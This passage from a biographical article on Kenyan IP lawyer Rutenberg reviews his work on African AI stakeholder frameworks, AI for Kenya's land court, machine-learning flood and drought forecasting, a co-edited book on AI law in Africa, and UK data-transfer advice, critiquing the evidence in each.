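- **Political equality** is the ability to influence public rules. The authors grouped it with legitimacy, meaning that AI must comply with the law.
- **Authenticity** is the ability to maintain a personal or shared identity. The authors also used it for holding companies to their stated values.

Each claim has two roles, which makes 18 categories in all. These are some of the authors' examples:

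| Claim and role | Primary | Secondary | Tertiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic: capitalists | Developers, investors | Human resources staff | Netflix users |
| Economic: beneficiaries | Clinic that earns more by using AI | Pharmacy that gains sales as a result | Competing firms |
| Political: regulators | Legislatures | Inspectors | Lobbyists |
| Political: activists | Citizens whose rights AI affects | Lawyers | Legal defence funds |
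| Authenticity: authenticators | Developers holding their employer to its mission | Consumer protection agencies | Consumers concerned about how a product is made |
| Authenticity: advocates | Communities using the product | Communities a company has courted | African Union |

The categories are meant to help researchers decide who is responsible for a problem and who should hold them to account. CIPIT used them in a study of the gender gap in Africa's AI workforce to compare the responsibility of company owners (primary capitalists) with that of hiring managers (secondary capitalists).

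A serious objection to the framework is that it leaves out differences in power, including foreign control. A Kenyan programmer and a Californian investor can both be primary capitalists in the same company, even though the investor may be able to close it and the programmer cannot. The 2020 survey had already cited a study of East African start-ups in which 90 per cent of the funding went to foreign founders. If ownership is one of the main ways African AI differs, a framework designed for Africa should account for it.

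The three authors accepted part of this criticism, acknowledging that the framework does not measure influence, correct unequal power or settle conflicts of interest. They said these problems were better handled case by case. That is reasonable for a first list of the groups involved, but it means the framework alone cannot show whether an arrangement is fair. Their method also fits poorly with their aim of not relying on dominant Western voices. They ranked their sources by reliability, and their examples of the top rank were the *New York Times*, the *Economist*, the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

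The question of control remains important. Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa’s AI future* (2026) describes a debate ranging from hopes of leapfrogging older technology to warnings of "a new extraction economy".

### AI for Kenya's land court

Rutenberg wrote *Utilizing AI to Improve Efficiency of the Environment and Land Court* with Ogonjo, Gitonga and another CIPIT colleague for a workshop on AI and legal work in June 2021. They proposed using AI to reduce the court's backlog. Kenya had created the court partly to relieve the High Court of land cases, but it soon had a backlog of its own. In 2019–20 it had 13,630 cases more than a year old, including 2,920 pending for more than five years.

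The authors gathered their own figures by searching court records on the Kenya Law website. They counted 14,686 pending land cases, about 115 per judge, with an average age of three years. In most of the counties they studied, cases that the court dismissed had waited longer than those it decided.

They proposed four separate tools:

1. **Legal research.** Software would find earlier judgments relevant to a case. In a 2018 study, lawyers using such tools finished their research 24.5 per cent faster.
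2. **Transcription.** Speech recognition would produce a first transcript of each hearing for a person to correct. It cost about 25 US cents a minute, compared with $1 for a Kenyan transcription service, but was less accurate with accented speech.
3. **Prediction.** A model trained on past cases would estimate whether a new case was likely to be dismissed and how long it would take. People with weak claims might then settle elsewhere, and the court could hear short cases first.
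4. **Online dispute resolution.** A platform would suggest a settlement or decision, which a judge could review. This could help people in the 18 counties that had no land court.

The team did not build or test any of these tools. Its evidence that they would work came from elsewhere, including a model that predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 75 per cent accuracy. A Kenyan model that was wrong a quarter of the time could lead people with good claims to give up. Hearing short cases first would reduce the average wait, but might further delay the oldest and most complicated disputes. The team did recognise the risk of bias, and that wealthy litigants might have better access to prediction tools.

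Lack of money was a more immediate obstacle. The authors blamed the backlog largely on underfunding, which had left the judiciary with only 55 per cent of the staff it needed. Underfunding had already halted the judiciary's purchase of speech-to-text software. An earlier project to bring internet access to the courts had also stalled after costing 40 million shillings, about £300,000. The authors expected AI to save money in the long run, partly because the court would need fewer junior lawyers, but they did not calculate the cost of the whole system.

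Later researchers at Strathmore did test AI on legal records. A separate CIPIT study, *Leveraging AI in the Kenyan Judiciary*, examined whether text classification could fill in missing details in records from the Employment and Labour Relations Court. Mule (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence to improve efficiency in the judiciary*, tested the language model BERT on classifying cases and found it most useful where missing a relevant case would be worse than flagging an irrelevant one. According to Gitonga (2023), in *Judiciary splits Environment and Lands Court*, the judiciary reorganised the land court to speed up its work, creating separate divisions for environmental and land cases.

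## Climate research, a book on AI law, and posts after the directorship, 2022 to 2026

Rutenberg stepped down as director of CIPIT in 2022. He still held the post on 25 January that year, when the UK Government's *Global data experts fire up government’s plans to promote free flow* listed him as a member of a new advisory council. His profiles don't give the exact date he left the post or the reason. Melissa Omino, who had written about AI with him in 2021, was director by December 2023, according to the contributors' notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa* (Ncube, Oriakhogba and colleagues, 2023), which he co-edited. She may have succeeded him directly, but the notes don't give her start date. Creative Commons' *Melissa Omino* describes CIPIT under her leadership as a hub for AI policy and data governance, whose research includes mapping AI applications across Africa.

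He stayed at Strathmore. He appears as a senior lecturer in the January 2022 list, and by November 2023 he was an associate professor, the post he still holds. CIPIT now lists him as "Founder" and describes him as a practising intellectual property lawyer. He is also an associate member of the Center for Law, Technology, and Society at the University of Ottawa.

### Forecasting floods and droughts in Kenya

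In 2021 Rutenberg, Gwagwa and Omino published a handbook chapter on how AI might help Africa adapt to climate change. In 2022 Rutenberg and five co-authors published a more technical study in *Climatic Change* on whether openly available weather data and machine learning could warn Kenyan farmers of floods and droughts. Two co-authors collected and analysed the data, and Rutenberg helped review and edit the manuscript.

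The team compared three kinds of weather record for 1992 to 2020:

- **Regional climate models** are computer simulations that estimate the weather over areas about 50 kilometres across. The team tested three, from centres in Germany, Canada and Britain.
- **Satellite records** estimate rainfall over areas about four kilometres across. The team used two.
- **Weather station data** describe conditions at a single point. The team obtained them from an online platform that combines readings from several networks.

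For floods, they began with Ahero, a town on the River Nyando in western Kenya. They calculated an index that compares each month's rainfall with what is normal for the place, and treated any value above 2 as a flood risk. They then tested which of four programs for detecting unusual readings would pick out the same months. The best was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags readings that end up on their own after only a few splits.

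With weather station data, the isolation forest scored 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of risky months from normal ones. With data from the climate models, none of the four programs could separate them. The simulations produced far too little rain. The British model's average for Ahero was 0.57 millimetres, compared with 3.84 in one of the satellite records.

The team studied drought in Turkana and Wajir, two dry counties in the north. They used an index that subtracts the water a place could lose to evaporation from the rain it receives, and counted values below −1.5 as drought. They then trained neural networks to predict drought from rainfall and temperature. Networks using weather station data were the most accurate, at 78 to 90 per cent. The best result from a climate model on data held back from training was 57 per cent, but the team still called the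 models' performance on drought adequate.

The index follows a roughly normal distribution, so only about 7 per cent of months should fall below −1.5. Someone who forecast "no drought" every month would therefore be right about 93 per cent of the time, which is better than the reported 78 to 90 per cent. On the scale that corrects for this, the networks using station data scored 0.65 on the held-back data, which is better than guessing but weak for a warning system.

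A more serious problem was that Kenya had no archive of past floods and droughts to check the results against. The team had to rely on indices calculated from the same weather records it was testing. If the records missed a real flood, the index would miss it too, and the test would not count this as an error by the program.

Even the station readings that the paper used as ground truth were doubtful. At Kitale, a farming town in the Rift Valley, they averaged about 40 millimetres of rain a month, or less than 500 a year, but the paper gives the town's annual rainfall as 1,808 millimetres. Daily satellite estimates for Kitale and Wajir had almost no correlation with the station readings, at 0.06 or below.

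The authors concluded that more weather stations would improve forecasts and that satellites could help fill the gaps. They acknowledged that their findings needed checking against records of actual events. They planned to estimate the risks to particular crops and compare the results with the methods Kenyan insurers use. The case for more stations is convincing, but the study does not show that either of its preferred methods is ready to guide farmers.

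### A book on AI and African law

Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for the climate study and supported *Artificial Intelligence and the Law in Africa* through a grant to CIPIT. Rutenberg edited the book with Caroline Ncube, Desmond Oriakhogba and Tobias Schonwetter, who all worked at South African universities. LexisNexis published it in 2023, and the electronic edition has a licence that allows free non-commercial sharing. The four editors co-wrote the first and last of its 16 chapters, and Rutenberg has no chapter of his own.

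The editors thought that most books on AI and law dealt with other parts of the world, and that those about Africa covered only particular topics. They wanted a broader book on what is distinctive about the continent, whether its existing laws are adequate, and what should replace them if not. The chapters between theirs cover subjects including human rights, elections, consumer credit, health, labour, mining, farming and the legal profession. The opening chapter discusses ChatGPT and image generators, but no chapter is devoted to them.

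The opening chapter also quotes Rutenberg's 2019 assessment that the outlook for AI in Africa was positive because research centres and informal groups of developers were taking an interest. He added that governments needed "coherent and strong policies" to gain the benefits and protect people from harm. Four years later, he and his co-editors found more activity, including new research institutes and a call from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights for a study of AI, but they still described the result as piecemeal.

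Some of their financial evidence is unreliable. They give $15.7 trillion first as a forecast of global investment in AI by 2030 and then as the size of the AI market, but the figure is the consultancy PwC's estimate of how much AI could add to the world's economic output. They also repeat a forecast that Africa could capture 10 per cent of this supposed market. Their figures for AI investment, $17.5 million in Africa in 2019 and $91.9 billion worldwide in 2022, are more useful and show an enormous gap, although the years differ.

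The book's central argument is that African countries should write their own rules instead of copying European ones. The strongest support comes from chapters that identify a local condition a foreign law would probably miss:

- **Mining.** Many African miners work on a small scale with basic tools. Kennedy Chege and Victoria Nalule argue that rules for AI in mining must address the technological problems of these miners, as well as the automated machinery of large companies.
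- **Credit.** Ogochukwu Monye explains how a lender can discriminate against women without recording anyone's sex. Career choices and ways of using language can reveal it, and software trained on past decisions may learn to treat those clues as signs of risk.
- **Indigenous knowledge.** Omino and Angeline Wairegi, both of CIPIT, consider using AI to preserve such knowledge in Kenya. They find that intellectual property and data protection laws do not protect communities well enough, and propose giving them control of their data and payment when companies profit from it.

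In the last chapter, the editors compare three ways of regulating AI. A government can require systems to follow general principles, such as transparency and respect for human rights. It can impose stricter duties where the risk is greater, as the European Union does. Or it can set up a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. The editors warn that sandboxes may put commercial interests ahead of public protection. They also mention President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as a further tool, but the next president can cancel such an order, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

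The editors do not choose among these approaches, and they leave governments to decide between one general AI law and separate rules for each sector. Either way, the editors want the rules to tackle bias, protect personal data, put people first and serve development. This makes the advice adaptable to many countries, but it doesn't tell legislators what kind of law to write, which is the first practical question they face.

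Their advice on data is more specific, but harder to apply consistently. They recommend giving "pre-eminence" to rules that promote access to AI and its use, because African developers lack data. Yet they also endorse strict protection for health records and community control of indigenous knowledge. These principles conflict if, for example, a community refuses to let a developer use its knowledge of medicinal plants. The chapter on health partly resolves this by putting protection from abuse ahead of the fear that regulation will slow innovation. The editors could have made that priority a general rule.

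### Advice to Britain on moving data across borders

In January 2022, Rutenberg joined the International Data Transfer Expert Council, a group of 20 specialists advising the British government. Many countries restrict the personal data that organisations may send abroad, and their rules often conflict. Some require companies to keep data, or a copy of it, inside the country, which is known as data localisation. Britain had left the European Union and wanted to make its own arrangements with trading partners.

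The International Data Transfer Expert Council's *Towards a Sustainable, Multilateral, and Universal Solution for International Data Transfers* (November 2023) makes eight recommendations, most of which support a proposal that Britain lead the way towards a single international framework for personal data. Data transfers have no governing body comparable to the World Trade Organization for trade or WIPO for intellectual property. The Council feared that without a shared framework the world would divide into "data blocs" with incompatible rules.

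The Council thought a binding treaty would provide real stability but admitted that one was "not realistic in the foreseeable future". In the meantime, it wanted countries to accept one another's existing safeguards, such as standard contract terms in which the recipient promises to protect the data, and privacy policies that bind every company in a corporate group. National or regional authorities usually approve these safeguards, so a multinational may need several approvals for the same practice. The Council proposed negotiating them internationally so that approval in one country would count in others.

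It also wanted regulators to weigh how likely and how serious a harm is, instead of blocking transfers over theoretical risks. Companies would gain a good deal from that change, and they were well represented on the Council. The UK Government's *International Data Transfers Expert Council (closed)* lists 20 final members. Seven worked for businesses including Google, Microsoft, Apple and Mastercard, five came from law firms or industry groups, and five came from universities. Another member, Nigel Cory of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, co-wrote a study that formed some of the Council's main evidence. The Council cited it to show that localisation measures had risen from 67 to 144 in four years and that such restrictions reduce trade and productivity.

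The advice on government surveillance is less obviously in business's interest. The Council asked Britain to publish a plain-language explanation of how it meets the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) principles on government access to data held by companies. It also suggested a public library of such statements from many countries. Mutung'u and Rutenberg had raised a related concern about state surveillance in their 2020 commentary on Kenya's digital identity scheme.

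Rutenberg was the only member from an African institution. The Council worked in four subgroups and issued its recommendations collectively, so his individual contribution is unknown. Several of its proposals concern countries like Kenya, including one to help governments with new data protection laws fund and train regulators. The Council also advised Britain to learn from Kenya, Brazil and Indonesia, which it said had considered strict data localisation and then moved away from it.

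The Council had asked to continue with a rotating membership and to work next on a plan for carrying out its recommendations. The government closed it on 18 March 2025, saying the Council had fulfilled its objectives.

### Forestry and AI

Rutenberg's other current post is at CIFOR-ICRAF, which studies forests and agroforestry (growing trees alongside crops or livestock). CIFOR-ICRAF says the Center for International Forestry Research and World Agroforestry joined forces in 2019. Its website now directs visitors to one called Landscape Alliance, which may be the organisation's new name.

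Two undated profiles describe the job differently. Open AIR calls him adviser to the chief executive and says he is developing a programme for scientists and policymakers on agroforestry, climate change, land management and new technologies, mainly AI. Space in Africa calls him an intellectual property adviser. He may have held the two roles one after the other, or they may be parts of one job. Neither profile gives a starting date or any results from the programme.

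The programme matches the interests of Éliane Ubalijoro, who became chief executive in May 2023. The Global Landscapes Forum reported when announcing her appointment that she wanted to combine the organisation's knowledge of forestry and farming with detailed satellite data and AI. She hoped this would support biodiversity and make it easier to see how much carbon each project was really storing.

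The work would bring together subjects that Rutenberg had previously studied separately. A model that estimates carbon from satellite images must be checked against measurements on the ground, and the 2022 climate study found such local data badly lacking in Kenya. Such a model also raises legal questions about who owns the images, the measurements and the finished model, and whether farmers can use them. In the 2023 book, Titilayo Adebola and Ebuka Ibeke list poor data, unresolved intellectual property rights, weak infrastructure and a shortage of technical skills among the main obstacles to AI in African agriculture.
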